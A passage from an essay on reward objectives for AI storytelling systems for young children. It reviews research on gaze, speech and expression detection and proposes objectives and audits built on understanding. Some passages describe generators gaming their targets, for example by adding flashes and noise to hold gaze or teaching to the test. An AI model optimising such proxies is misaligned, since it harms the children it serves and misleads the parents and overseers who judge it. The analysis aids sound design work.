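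Erel and colleagues found that iCatcher+ stayed above 80 per cent average agreement across ages, ethnic groups and skin tones. But they tested it on only 45 home videos, and three-quarters of the infants in the home collection were White, so they could have missed moderate differences. Disability is a clearer concern. *Introducing the kollaR package*, which describes software for analysing eye movements, notes that noisy gaze data are common in young children and in people with neurodevelopmental conditions.

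Facial expressions are harder to read than gaze. In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) tested five expression-recognition models trained almost entirely on adult faces. On photographs of children aged two to eight, the models chose the right expression 49 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 66 per cent for untrained adults. On video of children reacting spontaneously, the models scored 30 to 42 per cent, while always answering "happy" would have scored 34.

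The models were correct only 46 per cent of the time when a child's mouth was open, compared with 69 per cent when it was closed. Their usual mistake was to read an open mouth as surprise. Children open their mouths to laugh, sing and answer questions, so a system that relied on these models would often misread children at some of the most interesting moments.

Accuracy was about the same for White and Black children, at 61 and 60 per cent, and Hallmen and colleagues conclude that skin tone doesn't explain the errors. It was lower for South Asian children, at 53 per cent, but there were only ten of them. Accuracy was similar across most ages. Retraining the last layer of each model on a few dozen children raised accuracy on new children from the same collection to between 81 and 87 per cent. The improvement mostly didn't carry over to other collections, so a company would need labelled pictures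 of children like its own users, taken in similar conditions. It would be collecting more pictures of children's faces to support a signal that shouldn't be in the reward anyway, and which EU law restricts in nurseries.

Spoken answers are a better target, but a system has to transcribe them correctly. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes an earlier system with a word error rate of 57.8 per cent for three- to five-year-olds in noisy preschool classrooms. A newer method identifies who is speaking, then transcribes the speech with Whisper, a speech-recognition model. Its word error rate was 15.0 per cent for children and 14.7 per cent for adults on one private set of recordings. Toddlers' speech remains difficult to recognize, and a model trained partly on it still got 60 per cent of speech sounds wrong in recordings of two children.

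In *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026), speech recognition was much worse for children than for adults, and worse again for children with more severe symptoms of autism. If a system simplifies the story after every wrong answer, an autistic child it mishears will get easier stories than she needs. The system should treat an unclear answer as no answer and offer her pictures to tap.

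Software also struggles with pointing and other gestures. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) asked AI models about 12-second clips of young children with adults or other children. On questions about gaze, shared attention and what somebody did at a particular moment, the best model answered 73.7 per cent correctly and people 92.4 per cent. The model did slightly better than people on attention to objects, but scored 62.0 per cent to their 93.2 per cent on whether two people were attending to the same thing.

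The models that Huynh and colleagues tested tended to miss brief actions, and a toddler's pointing gesture can last less than a second. They tested open models and two lightweight commercial ones, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. For now, an adult should score pointing and imitation.

### A storyteller that follows the child's gaze

*Gaze-Informed Proactive AI Assistance for Children Exploring Picture Books* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes Ollie, an assistant that uses gaze as an input. Ollie is built for scenes crowded with characters and small events. It waits until a child's gaze settles on one part of the picture, then tells a short story that starts there.

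People divide each picture into 12 to 15 regions beforehand. Every half-second, software calculates how concentrated the child's gaze is:

concentration = (F_top + 1) ÷ (F_all + 2)

F_top is how long she looked at the region she viewed most, and F_all is the total for all regions, both adjusted for region size. The added 1 and 2 keep the score away from the extremes. With invented values of 6 for a shed and 1 each for a tree and a fence, the score is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. If she spreads her gaze more evenly, with values of 3, 3 and 2, the score falls to 0.4.

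A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of noisy readings, uses these scores to estimate whether the child is attending to one region or looking around. It adjusts to each child's gaze for five seconds before it starts and keeps adjusting as she looks.

Once the model detects attention to a region, Ollie makes that region blink three times. A language model then generates a story that links the region to a second one and ends with a question. Ollie picks the second region because it is nearby, it contains similar objects or the child looked at it recently.

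Wu and colleagues first checked the detector against recordings of four children, in which two of the researchers had marked moments of attention. Of the half-seconds the detector flagged, 79 per cent were ones the researchers had marked, and it found 77 per cent of all the marked half-seconds. But the researchers had marked 70 per cent of the half-seconds in the test, so a rule that flagged every one would have been right 70 per cent of the time and missed nothing, which makes the detector's results less impressive than they sound.

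In the main experiment, 22 children aged five to eight explored three pictures with this version of Ollie and three with a version that ignored their gaze. That second version always waited three seconds and then chose both regions at random.

| | Following gaze | Random regions |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the first region during its story | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Time looking at the first region | 6.48 seconds | 1.67 seconds |
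| Looked at the second region | 54.1% | 35.5% |
| Time on the second region, if they looked | 1.08 seconds | 1.02 seconds |

The differences in how long children looked at the first region and how often they looked at the second were statistically significant. Fifteen children preferred the version that followed their gaze, four preferred the other and three had no preference. Fifteen of the 16 parents also preferred the gaze-following version, though only six of them said they would use such an assistant at home.

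The long looks at the first region are hard to attribute to the story. Children in the gaze condition were already looking at that region, so interest or attentional inertia might have kept them there even if Ollie had said nothing. The second region was often close by or one they had just looked at, so they might have turned to it anyway. A version that detected the child's gaze and then stayed silent would have been a useful comparison. The two versions tested also differed in when they spoke, so the experiment can't separate the effect of good timing from that of choosing the right region.

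Wu and colleagues recorded where the children looked and asked whether they liked Ollie. They did not ask what had happened in the stories or otherwise measure comprehension. Ollie couldn't measure it either, because it asked questions but had no way to receive the answers.

The researchers designed Ollie to follow the child's exploration instead of directing it, but they judged its success partly by how long it held children's attention on the region it was describing and how often it led them to the next one. A child who listened happily while looking around the rest of the picture would have counted against it. One reason children gave for preferring the random version was that they didn't have to keep looking at a particular part of the picture.

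This mismatch did little harm in the experiment, because Ollie was not rewarded for long looks. Gaze was an input that determined when Ollie spoke and what it spoke about. The researchers also set limits, because children in a pilot study had tended to lose interest after about three stories. Ollie paused after three stories while the child chose whether to continue, and no picture lasted longer than five minutes.

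If a company trained the same assistant to increase the 6.48 seconds, gaze would become the target, even if the camera, the regions and the language model stayed the same. The assistant might learn to blink more often, tell longer stories and prefer regions with fire engines. The company could truthfully tell parents that the assistant still followed the child's gaze.

### Three responses to a look away

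The three-year-old who turned from the lost-dog story to a toy on the floor presents the same choice. The system can flash the screen, simplify the story or stop, but its data don't show why she looked away, and it may have detected the look away in error.

| Response | If she is lost | If she is tired or finished | If she is briefly distracted, or the camera is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash and make a sound | She looks back at a story she still can't follow | She stays longer than she wanted to | It interrupts her for nothing |
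| Simplify the story | She can follow it again | She gets an easier story that she doesn't want | The story is a little easier than it needs to be |
| Stop | She loses a story she might have enjoyed with help | She is free to play | The story ends too soon, but she can ask for it again |

The flash gained the most looking in the invented figures, yet it is the worst choice in every column, or close to it. It also makes the child's gaze less useful as evidence, because once she has looked back at a flash, her gaze no longer indicates whether she had stopped following.

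Simplifying and stopping are each right some of the time, so the system should gather more evidence before choosing. It could wait a few seconds, since many looks away are short or false, and then show her three pictures at the end of the scene and ask where the dog is. If she taps the wrong one, it tells the next part more simply. If she taps the right one, it carries on as before. If she doesn't answer, it lets the story end there.

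Her looking away is an input throughout. The system earns a reward for her answers, not for getting her eyes back on the screen. The ending is a limit, so the system can't skip it to get another answer. Nobody has tested this sequence. A shy or sulky child might not answer even though she wanted more, in which case she or a parent can restart the story.

### Babies' gaze and comprehension

A baby can't tell the system where the dog is, so a designer might use her gaze to measure comprehension instead. That works only if her gaze changes when her comprehension does. In the *Teletubbies* experiment, babies' looking at 6 and 12 months hardly changed when the programme stopped making sense, and a more accurate camera wouldn't solve that problem.

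A subtler pattern in babies' eye movements might reveal whether they understand a programme. Babies look away less while they can still learn where a shape will appear next, but predicting a shape is much simpler than following a story. To find a pattern that reveals comprehension, researchers would have to train software on examples of babies who had understood a programme and babies who hadn't. They can't reliably tell these groups apart, because the babies can't answer questions and rarely point on request.

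An adult could test later whether a baby imitates something she saw on the screen. That would be evidence of learning, but it would come after the programme had ended and cover only one action from the story. Researchers would then have to show that some live pattern of gaze predicted the imitation, and that it still did so once a generator was optimized to produce that pattern. They would also have to account for help from the adult beside the baby, which can greatly increase how much she looks.

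A generator has nothing it can fairly optimize while children under 18 months watch. If a family uses one anyway, it should play a short programme that doesn't adapt, then stop and let the adult decide whether the baby would like another.

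## Writing an objective built on understanding

From about 18 months, children can begin to show what they have understood, which gives designers a better signal to optimize than looking. To build an objective on understanding, designers have to decide what a child should gain, how to measure that gain later, and which limits to set. They also have to decide whether the system should learn from one child as she watches or from groups of children beforehand.

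### A goal and a delayed test

A useful goal names something a child can do. The lost-dog story, for instance, could teach three- and four-year-olds to use the words "behind", "under" and "inside". The next day, an adult would hide a toy dog in several places in and around a box and ask the child each time where it was. A two-year-old could do a version that requires no speech, such as putting the dog under a cup when asked.

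A child can't pass this test just by remembering that the story ended behind a shed. The delay also helps, because a child tested right after the story might only repeat the last words she heard.

Other children of the same age should take the test without having seen the story. If 50 per cent of them pass and 65 per cent of the viewers pass, the story should be credited with the difference of 15 percentage points. Without that comparison, a system could get a high score for stories that cover what children already know.

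But a next-day test produces very little data. Suppose that 60 per cent of children pass after one version of the story and 70 per cent after another. Researchers would need about 350 children for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. A system that gave one child a story and a single-question test every day would need nearly two years to collect as many results, and by then the child would have outgrown the story.

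Most tuning should therefore happen offline, in groups of children whose parents have agreed to take part. At home, the system can still respond to a child, for example by simplifying the story when she answers wrongly. But it should follow rules that have already worked in the test groups instead of experimenting on her. She loses a little, since rules that suit most children won't always suit her. Researchers could reduce this loss by testing separate rules for groups such as children with smaller vocabularies.

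### The constrained problem

Written as a formula, the objective is:

maximize U(x)

subject to A(x) ≥ A₀, F(x) ≤ F₀ and T(x) ≤ T₀

Here x is a programme together with its rules for responding to a child, and U is how much it improves results on the delayed test. A is willing attention, or how much children watch when toys are within reach and they are free to leave. F is flicker, the average change in brightness between frames, and T is the length of a session. The programme must also stop as soon as a child asks, regardless of the effect on U.

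The minimum for attention rules out programmes that children don't want to watch. It can be fairly low, since the five-year-olds with toys around them understood *Sesame Street* as well as those who looked about twice as much. Producers should check it only in the test groups, because if a system at home had to keep each child above the minimum, flashing whenever she looked away would help it do so.

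The research on pace and flicker doesn't identify a safe ceiling. Designers could start from the levels of both in programmes that children have shown they understand, and add a ceiling on sudden loud sounds, which flicker doesn't capture. These ceilings need to be absolute, unlike the soft limits in Kuaishou's advertising system.

In the invented example, looking is 0.4 + 0.2s and understanding is 1 − 1.5s, where s is salience and clarity, c, is 1 − s. Suppose the designers require looking of at least 0.44:

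0.4 + 0.2s ≥ 0.44, so s ≥ 0.2

Understanding falls as salience rises, so the best choice is the lowest salience that meets the minimum. That gives s = 0.2 and c = 0.8, with understanding of 0.70, compared with −0.50 for the generator that maximized looking.

The minimum for looking lowers understanding, however. Without it, the system would choose s = 0 and understanding would reach 1.00. Each extra 0.01 of looking reduces understanding by 0.075, so a minimum of 0.48 would bring understanding down to 0.40. Before adding salience to reach the minimum, designers should try writing a story that more children want to watch. If they had capped salience at 0.1, no version could meet both the cap and the minimum, and they should then drop the story and keep the cap.

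This objective reverses the roles in Kuaishou's design, where Cheng and colleagues made user feedback the objective and quality a constraint. In the example, the reversal seems at first to make no difference, because maximizing looking while keeping understanding at 0.70 or more also leads to s = 0.2. The two objectives separate when the generator improves. Suppose better writing adds 0.15 to understanding at every level of salience:

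| Objective | Salience | Looking | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize understanding, with looking at least 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Maximize looking, with understanding at least 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

Children get the whole benefit of the better writing when the system optimizes for understanding. A system that optimizes for looking uses the improvement to add salience, and children understand no more than before.

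### How public television sets its goals

Children's television producers have worked towards learning goals for decades without writing them as formulas. David Lowenstein, the former PBS Kids executive, told the Brookings panel that *Sesame Street*'s makers brought in psychologists, educators and researchers as equal partners with the writers and producers. Before anybody wrote a script, they agreed on what children should understand, think or feel. PBS Kids adopted the same approach and tests unfinished programmes to learn what to revise. It judges the results by whether children become more curious, ask more questions or improve in early reading and mathematics.

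Specialists stay involved after the goals are set. The lead adviser on *Lyla in the Loop*, a PBS Kids series about solving problems, follows every script from brainstorming to final draft and checks it against the broadcaster's learning framework, according to Boston University's *Learning Through Screen Time*.

Good educational programmes do teach children. A 2019 meta-analysis by Hurwitz, described in *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children’s Science Learning from Television Shows* (Xu, He and colleagues), combined 45 randomized trials and found that children with access to the programmes gained about a month and a half of literacy learning beyond normal growth. Such trials can't separate the effect of setting goals first from the effect of talented writers and generous budgets, so they support the whole process but not any one step in it.

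### Characters that respond to answers

A programme can also ask children questions while they watch. In Tech Brew's *How PBS is using AI to help kids learn* (2024), Sara DeWitt of PBS Kids explained that children remember more of a show when they talk about it with somebody, and that preschoolers already answer aloud when a character such as Daniel Tiger asks them something.

Xu and her team built on this habit with two 11-minute episodes of *Elinor Wonders Why*, a PBS Kids science series. About ten times in each episode, Elinor asks a question and listens. In one episode she has built a cardboard car, and she asks how she and her friends made it go faster. Speech recognition transcribes the child's answer, and other software sorts it into one of several categories the researchers prepared. If the child mentions the car's shape, Elinor explains why a streamlined shape is faster. If the child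 is wrong or unsure, Elinor offers a choice between the car's colour, its cupholder and its shape. If the child stays silent, Elinor encourages them once, then moves on.

The researchers randomly assigned children aged four to seven to watch this version, the ordinary broadcast, or a version in which Elinor asked the same questions but gave a fixed reply after a pause. The 246 children who finished the study took a science test right after each episode.

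| Version | Average score out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Broadcast | 25.06 |
| Questions with fixed replies | 26.87 |
| Questions with responsive replies | 28.41 |

After adjusting for age, language and earlier science knowledge, Xu and colleagues found that children who used the responsive version scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who watched the broadcast, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Their advantage over children who got fixed replies was 0.16, but that result was borderline (p = 0.046) and lost statistical significance when the researchers included four previously excluded children with unusually low scores. So the trial is good evidence for combining questions with replies, but weaker evidence that the replies add much to the questions.

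The test questions were different from Elinor's, and many required children to apply an idea to a new situation. The responsive version's advantage over the broadcast was at least as large on those questions, so Elinor's questions probably hadn't just prepared children for the test. But the children were six on average, and nobody tested them again the next day or week.

Elinor responded to each child but did not learn from any of them, because people had written her questions and replies in advance. She is a working example of the division suggested above, in which a system adapts at home by fixed rules and any tuning happens elsewhere.

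A smaller trial of the molting episode supports the same conclusion. *Examining Children's Scientific Misconceptions from an Educational Video*, a conference poster from April 2026, compared four conditions among 124 children aged four to seven, including one in which children interacted with a person. Children who watched with the AI character showed the fewest misconceptions.

Questions also help with stories that have no pictures to animate. In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele and Vigil, 2022), an adult or a conversational agent read to 117 children aged three to six, with or without asking questions. The questions improved comprehension, and the agent's worked about as well as the adult's. Children who were asked questions also talked more about the story and less about other things.

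The benefit may not reach every child. *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, by Cheng, Yin and colleagues, describes a similar experiment with 148 children from poorer families in Beijing. The chatbot again gave support comparable to a person's, but the gain in comprehension was for children whose language was already stronger. A system that maximizes an average score can do well by helping the children who need it least. Designers could guard against this by also requiring that children with weaker language gain.

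Longer trials are planned. *The effects of interactions with AI-enhanced media characters on learning computational thinking* outlines a comparison of *Lyla in the Loop* with and without AI dialogue among 160 children aged four to eight. Overdeck Family Foundation's *Evaluating the Impact of Lyla in the Loop* describes a six-week trial with about 150 children, which will measure what they learn and whether they persist with difficult tasks. The second trial tests the series' videos, games and activities together, so it won't isolate the effect of any one.

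### Stories generated to teach particular words

People wrote the episodes of *Elinor Wonders Why*, but a newer robot, ELLA, uses a language model to generate its stories. In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed the robot in the homes of ten children aged four to six for eight days. Parents chose four words their child didn't know, such as "clumsy" or "sympathy", and themes the child liked. Each story used one of the words about seven times, and ELLA asked questions about the story and the word. It told at most four stories a day.

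The children learned an average of 2.6 of their four words, judging by picture tests before and after. The study had no control group. The parents knew which words the researchers would test and sat in on many sessions, so they may have done some of the teaching.

The most encouraging evidence came from outside the sessions. A girl the researchers call Sarah was reading another book with a parent, in which a child kept trying to ride a bicycle. When asked what that was, Sarah answered "Perseverance...and gumption!" A boy described himself as "frisky" when he was excited about a toy he was building, and used "clumsy" when it fell apart. The objective should reward this kind of use away from the screen, though parents who expect to hear a word are also more likely to notice it.

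Speech recognition errors sometimes led ELLA to tell children they were wrong when they were right, or to say goodbye when they had asked for another story. After one such mistake, a four-year-old decided he didn't like ELLA because "she doesn't want to talk to me".

*Tinker Tales* (2026) describes another system that asks children questions, this time while they invent a story with it. The researchers tried both structured and open-ended questions with ten children aged six to eight, but did not design the study to find out which kind worked better.

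### A robot rewarded for engagement and learning

Unlike these systems, a robot called Tega, tested several years earlier, adjusted itself to maximize a child's learning. *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (Park, Grover and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-month trial in schools near Boston with 67 children aged four to six who were bilingual or learning English. Once a week for six to eight weeks, Tega told each child a story from a library of 81 picture books, asked questions, and invited the child to retell it.

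The robot used reinforcement learning to choose books whose words and grammar suited the child. Its reward for each sentence of a story was:

reward = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

The engagement score depended on whether the child answered the robot's question and how animated her face was compared with her usual range. The robot gained 25 to 100 points if she answered and lost 25 to 100 if she didn't. The learning score depended on her retelling. The robot lost 100 points if nothing in it matched the sentence. It scored 0 for a match in simple grammar and familiar words, 50 if either the words or the grammar challenged her, and 100 if both did.

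Park and colleagues included engagement so that the robot wouldn't always pick the hardest book. But the equal weights can favour excitement over learning:

| Child's response to one sentence | Engagement | Learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively face, answers, retells it in simple words she knew | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Calm face, answers, retells it simply with a new word | 25 | 50 | 37.5 |

The robot received more reward from the first child, though only the second used a new word. Under the constrained objective, it would receive no reward for a lively face.

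Children with the personalized Tega robot nevertheless did best on a test of 25 unfamiliar words that the researchers had put into four of the books. They got 49 per cent right, compared with 39 per cent for children whose robot followed a fixed sequence of books and 25 per cent for children with no robot. Guessing among the test's four pictures would also get 25 per cent right. The difference between the two robot groups was statistically significant (p = 0.028).

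This is also some of the best evidence of lasting learning, because the test came after all the sessions, when children might not have heard some of the words for more than a month.

The reason personalization helped is less clear. After eight sessions, the robot's choices had not settled into a stable pattern, because it had tried each of the 120 combinations of situation and sentence type fewer than four times on average. The children with the personalized robot also showed stronger skin responses, a sign of arousal, from the moment it greeted them. They may have come to look forward to its stories, or the groups may have differed from the start. Because no group had a robot rewarded for learning alone, the trial can't show whether the engagement half of the reward helped, did nothing or did harm.

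Studies of this sort also tend to look for benefits. In *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction*, Yang, Vindolet and colleagues (2023) reviewed work on robots, including Tega, that adapt to their users, and found that researchers had hardly examined the possible harms.

### Ways the objective could go wrong

A generator rewarded for test results will teach to the test if it can. For example, it might put "behind" into every sentence of the lost-dog story, which would probably improve the scores but ruin the story. People outside the team that builds the generator should therefore write the tests, change them often and keep them out of its training data.

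Even a secret test rewards the answers its writers expected. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) interviewed six parents about AI reading tools for *Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children*. Most of the parents objected that the tools steered children towards correct answers and left little room for children's own ideas. One parent said that children's questions may seem strange or silly but express their interests.

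ELLA had the same problem with Sarah. After a story about a pink axolotl, a kind of salamander, Sarah shouted to the robot to wait while she fetched her toy axolotl. The robot kept asking what the axolotl had done with her gumption. When Sarah came back and held up the toy, it explained what "gumption" meant. Her errand delayed the system's vocabulary goal, but many parents would have thought it the best part of the session.

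A system can calculate information gain without testing the child, but the measure captures how much a fact narrows down the possibilities, not whether the fact matters. If the dog could be in any of four places, learning which one is worth log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If his collar could be any of eight colours, learning the colour is worth log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A system rewarded for information gain would therefore score higher for revealing the collar than the hiding place, and it could earn 30 bits by showing ten dogs in random collars, even though the child would forget most of the colours by bedtime.

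Designers could count only information that serves the learning goal and that the child can use the next day, but they would then be relying on the delayed test to measure learning. Information gain is more useful as an input than as the objective. In the experiments, it helped predict when babies would look away, so it might help a system detect when a child has nothing left to learn from a scene.

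Because results will be late and scarce, companies will be tempted to look for substitutes. They could train a model to predict next-day scores from the answers children give during the story, much as Kuaishou fills gaps in its feedback with predicted engagement. A company could then compare many more versions, but the prediction is also a proxy, and the company would have to keep checking it against real tests. Companies could also train their systems on simulated children. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, note that simulation is attractive because people tire of long training sessions with a robot, but that realistic simulated people are hard to build. A four-year-old would be even harder to simulate, because she might answer a question about the story with something unrelated.

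Questions also interrupt the story. Elinor asks one about every minute, which may suit a science lesson but could spoil a bedtime story. ELLA sometimes cut children off mid-answer. Since the objective rewards how well the child does on a test the next day, a story doesn't need questions unless they help the child follow it. Designers could limit questions to the ends of scenes and offer some stories without any.

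The system may also cut jokes. If the dog comes home wearing the neighbour's hat and no test question covers the hat, keeping it earns the system no reward. Writers could mark scenes that the generator may not cut. A system rewarded per day would gain from adding another story even when the child needs rest, so it should be rewarded per story, with a fixed limit on how many a child can hear. One child in the ELLA study came close to such a limit, hearing 30 of a possible 32 stories in eight days.

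### Participation, parents' ratings and human editing

A company could reward active participation instead of waiting for test results. When Elinor's replies responded to what children said, those who answered more of her questions did considerably better on the science test (a correlation of 0.53). When her replies were fixed, the correlation was only 0.19. So participation is a fairly good clue to learning when the character responds to the child, although children who already know more science may answer more questions.

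Participation would still be easy to inflate. In a 2017 experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, Mickey Mouse praised children whatever they said. Children answered 35 per cent of his questions when the praise came after a fixed ten seconds, and 73 per cent when it came as soon as they finished speaking. Better timing doubled participation without making the questions better. In a family, the answers may also come from the wrong child, as they did in one of ELLA's successes, when an older sibling was whispering them.

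Parents' considered ratings would capture more of what matters than tests would, including things no test-writer would have thought to check, such as whether Sarah used "gumption" about a girl on a bicycle. The ratings should come a few days later and ask what the child said or did, not whether she seemed absorbed, since most adults in Shepherd's experiment took stillness for learning. Parents also want different things. Some parents interviewed by Chen and colleagues wanted a story about a snake to lead to facts about venom, while others were happy with just the story. An average of their ratings would describe neither group, so ratings work better for choosing one family's settings than for tuning a programme for everyone.

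Parents can also do more than give ratings. PAiREd, a prototype that researchers tried with 20 families of three- to five-year-olds, lets parents review and revise what a robot will say. Leech, Lin and colleagues designed an agent that encourages parents and children to talk to each other as they read. The agent is meant to improve that conversation, which a system that scores only the child's answers might displace.

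The oldest alternative is to have people edit the programme without automatic tuning. Editors can keep a joke because it is funny, and notice when a story passes its test but bores everyone. But they are slow and expensive, and their instincts can be wrong, which is why *Sesame Street* tested its episodes on children.

For a studio that makes a few dozen stories a year, editors using results from delayed tests are probably the best choice, because they can read every result and there are too few versions for software to search. Automatic tuning becomes worthwhile when a service offers thousands of variations, such as different reading levels or languages, but it still needs editors. Before ELLA went into any home, the researchers checked all of its stories and all of its prepared questions for safety, which meant checking 320 stories for ten children.

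### An objective for pure entertainment

A programme meant only to amuse children needs a different target, since it may be worth watching even if it teaches them nothing. Its makers could replace the comprehension test with a choice. The day after a test session, an adult would offer each child the same story, another story or a favourite toy, and the makers would reward the system when children chose the same story. The adult would also record whether the children had been happy during the story and had left it without a struggle.

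The story would have to be complete, because otherwise the system could use a cliffhanger to sway the child's choice. The objective would keep the ceilings on flicker and session length and the rule about stopping. It would drop the minimum for attention, because a child who wanders off from something meant purely for fun loses nothing.

The two objectives would often produce similar stories for older children, who can't laugh at the neighbour's hat unless they have followed whose hat it is. They would differ more for two-year-olds, who may love a song they barely understand. Neither objective would work for babies, who can't tell an adult the next day which story they want to see again.

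## Testing whether the system has drifted toward capture

A company may reward its generator for children's understanding and still end up with one that relies on flashes and noises. For example, if its model for predicting next-day scores slightly overrates noisy stories, each round of training will make the stories a little noisier. An outside team can look for this drift by comparing versions of the system from different stages of training.

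The company would have to give the team a frozen copy of the generator from before the tuning and another from after each round of tuning. The team then asks every copy for the same 50 stories. With only one story per copy, the team couldn't tell whether a difference came from the tuning or from one story happening to have a better plot. The team should decide what counts as a failure before it sees any results. The thresholds suggested here are starting points, since no research has established the right ones.

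### Measure the programmes

The first test, which doesn't require children, uses software to measure the flicker, cuts per minute and sound onsets (moments when a new sound begins) in every story. The team then compares the copies story by story.

Averages could hide how a closed-loop system responds when a child looks away. A tester can show the camera a recording of a child who turns her head away every 30 seconds and check whether flicker or noise rises in the ten seconds after each turn.

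A copy fails if it exceeds a ceiling in the objective or regularly produces a burst of flicker or noise after a child looks away. It also fails if any of the three measures has risen more than, say, 20 per cent above the untuned copy's level without a gain in next-day understanding. False alarms could come from a higher frame rate, a new drawing style, or sounds that mark important moments, such as a bark as the lost dog appears. Somebody should watch the flagged stories before the team reports a failure.

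The team should publish the raw numbers, because researchers don't agree on what "fast-paced" means. *A machine learning model to automatically identify fast-paced online videos for children* (Christensen, Roy and colleagues, 2025) lists the definitions in earlier studies. The slow film in one experiment changed scene every 15 seconds on average, while the fast cartoon in another changed every 11 seconds.

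Christensen and colleagues also trained a model to label YouTube videos as fast or slow from the amount of movement in them. Human coders agreed with 85 per cent of its "fast" labels and 83 per cent of its "slow" ones. About 72 per cent of the videos were fast, so these figures imply that the model labelled roughly four in ten slow videos as fast. It also doesn't detect cuts. The model could help to compare two copies, since similar errors would affect both, but it is too unreliable to justify rejecting an individual story.

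### Offer toys during viewing

Next, the team randomly assigns children aged three to six to watch stories from either the untuned copy or the latest one, and puts toys within reach of half of each group. It records how much the children look at the screen and then asks them about the story. In the 1979 experiment with *Sesame Street*, toys halved the time five-year-olds spent looking without reducing their understanding.

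The latest copy fails if toys reduce children's comprehension clearly more than they do with the untuned copy. That would suggest that the latest copy's effects draw children's eyes at the wrong moments. It also fails if children ignore the toys more than before but understand the story no better.

A story that conveys more of its information in pictures could cause a false alarm, because a child who looks away misses more. To check for this, the team can mark in advance which answers a child could get only from the pictures.

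### Scramble the shots

The third test is to play the latest copy's stories with their shots in random order. If children old enough to notice the shuffling look for as long as they do at the original order, the story's meaning probably isn't holding their attention.

Kirkorian and Anderson took care to change only the order of the shots. They split the video exactly at the cuts, moved each shot together with its sound, and kept it within its original segment. They also compared the brightness of the frames just before and after each cut. The index for this comparison averaged 0.70 in both the original and shuffled versions, so shuffling had not made the cuts more abrupt overall.

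The team should show each child only one version, since seeing a confusing version first can make children less interested in the second. It should compare the length of individual looks, which differed much more between versions than total looking time did in the *Teletubbies* experiment. The tuned copy fails if the looks of children aged two or older are no more than, say, a quarter longer for the normal version than for the confusing one, provided that the untuned copy's stories produced a larger gap.

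An alphabet song could fail this test without relying on capture, because it makes nearly as much sense in any order. Tracking where children look on the screen would also cause false alarms. Four-year-olds understand much of *Sesame Street*, but shuffling it barely changed where they looked. If a generated story is a single unbroken shot, the team can reverse each line of speech instead of shuffling it. The test isn't informative for babies under 18 months, because they don't notice the order.

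### Test understanding the next day

The team writes its questions after the company has frozen the copies, so the system can't have trained on those questions. The day after a child sees a story, a tester who doesn't know which version she saw asks her to use real objects to show what she understood. Some children who haven't seen any story take the same test.

Shepherd describes a useful procedure from the toy-monster experiment. After each answer, the experimenter gave no feedback, put the toy back, and shuffled all six toys, which made it harder for children to keep track of which they had already chosen.

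The clearest failure would be if the app's own scores rose from one round to the next while next-day scores stayed flat or fell. But a toddler who learned something from the screen may still score low the next day because she is shy with a stranger or doesn't connect the picture with the object. To check for this, the tester can ask a similar question with pictures. A child who succeeds only with pictures has learned something she can't yet use away from the screen.

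### Watch how children stop

In the fifth test, an adult tells the child it is time to stop when the story reaches its planned ending. Observers, who don't know which version she saw, then record how many reminders she needs, whether she gets upset and what she does for the next ten minutes.

Christensen and colleagues describe a theory that fast pacing and similar features encourage problematic media use by giving children fewer natural chances to disengage. They found no studies of how fast-paced online videos affect children, but they summarize an experiment in which Rose and colleagues (2022) showed three- and four-year-olds a fast and a slow episode of *Postman Pat* at home. The three-year-olds paid more attention to a task after the slow episode, but the four-year-olds showed no difference.

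The latest copy fails if children need clearly more reminders, or get upset more often, after using it than after using the untuned copy. Children also protest when a good story ends, so the team should look at what they do next. A child who complains and then hides a toy dog behind the sofa has probably enjoyed the story. One who keeps asking for the tablet but shows no interest in the dog is more worrying. Hunger and tiredness can also cause protests, but random assignment should spread them fairly evenly if there are enough children.

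### Report each group separately

Finally, the team reports every result by age, language, disability and family income. The copy fails if any group understands less than before, even if the average has risen.

The usual laboratory sample is poorly suited to this test. In Kirkorian and Anderson's study, 90 per cent of parents described their child as white, and parents averaged 17 years of education. Shepherd cites a survey in which half of children aged eight and under from low-income families watched YouTube daily, compared with 29 per cent from high-income families. The team should therefore recruit through nurseries and clinics. It should also let children answer by tapping, pointing or signing.

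Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If the team runs eight independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. The team should name the most important comparisons in advance and retest any surprising result with a new group of children.

### How many children the tests need

Suppose that 60 per cent of children answer a next-day question correctly after a story from the untuned copy, and the company believes that tuning has raised this to 70 per cent. The team wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. It also wants only a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference if there is none. With one yes-or-no question per child, the number needed in each group is:

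n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ 0.1²

= (1.322 + 0.565)² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 356

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level, the 0.842 from the 80 per cent power and the 0.65 from the average of the two success rates. The team needs 712 children in total.

Asking each child several questions reduces this number, but less than one might expect, because a child who gets one answer right is more likely to get the others right. If ρ is the correlation between a child's answers and k is the number of questions, the team multiplies 356 by [1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k:

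| Questions per child | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 356 | 356 |
| 3 | 143 | 190 | 262 |
| 5 | 100 | 157 | 243 |
| 10 | 68 | 132 | 228 |

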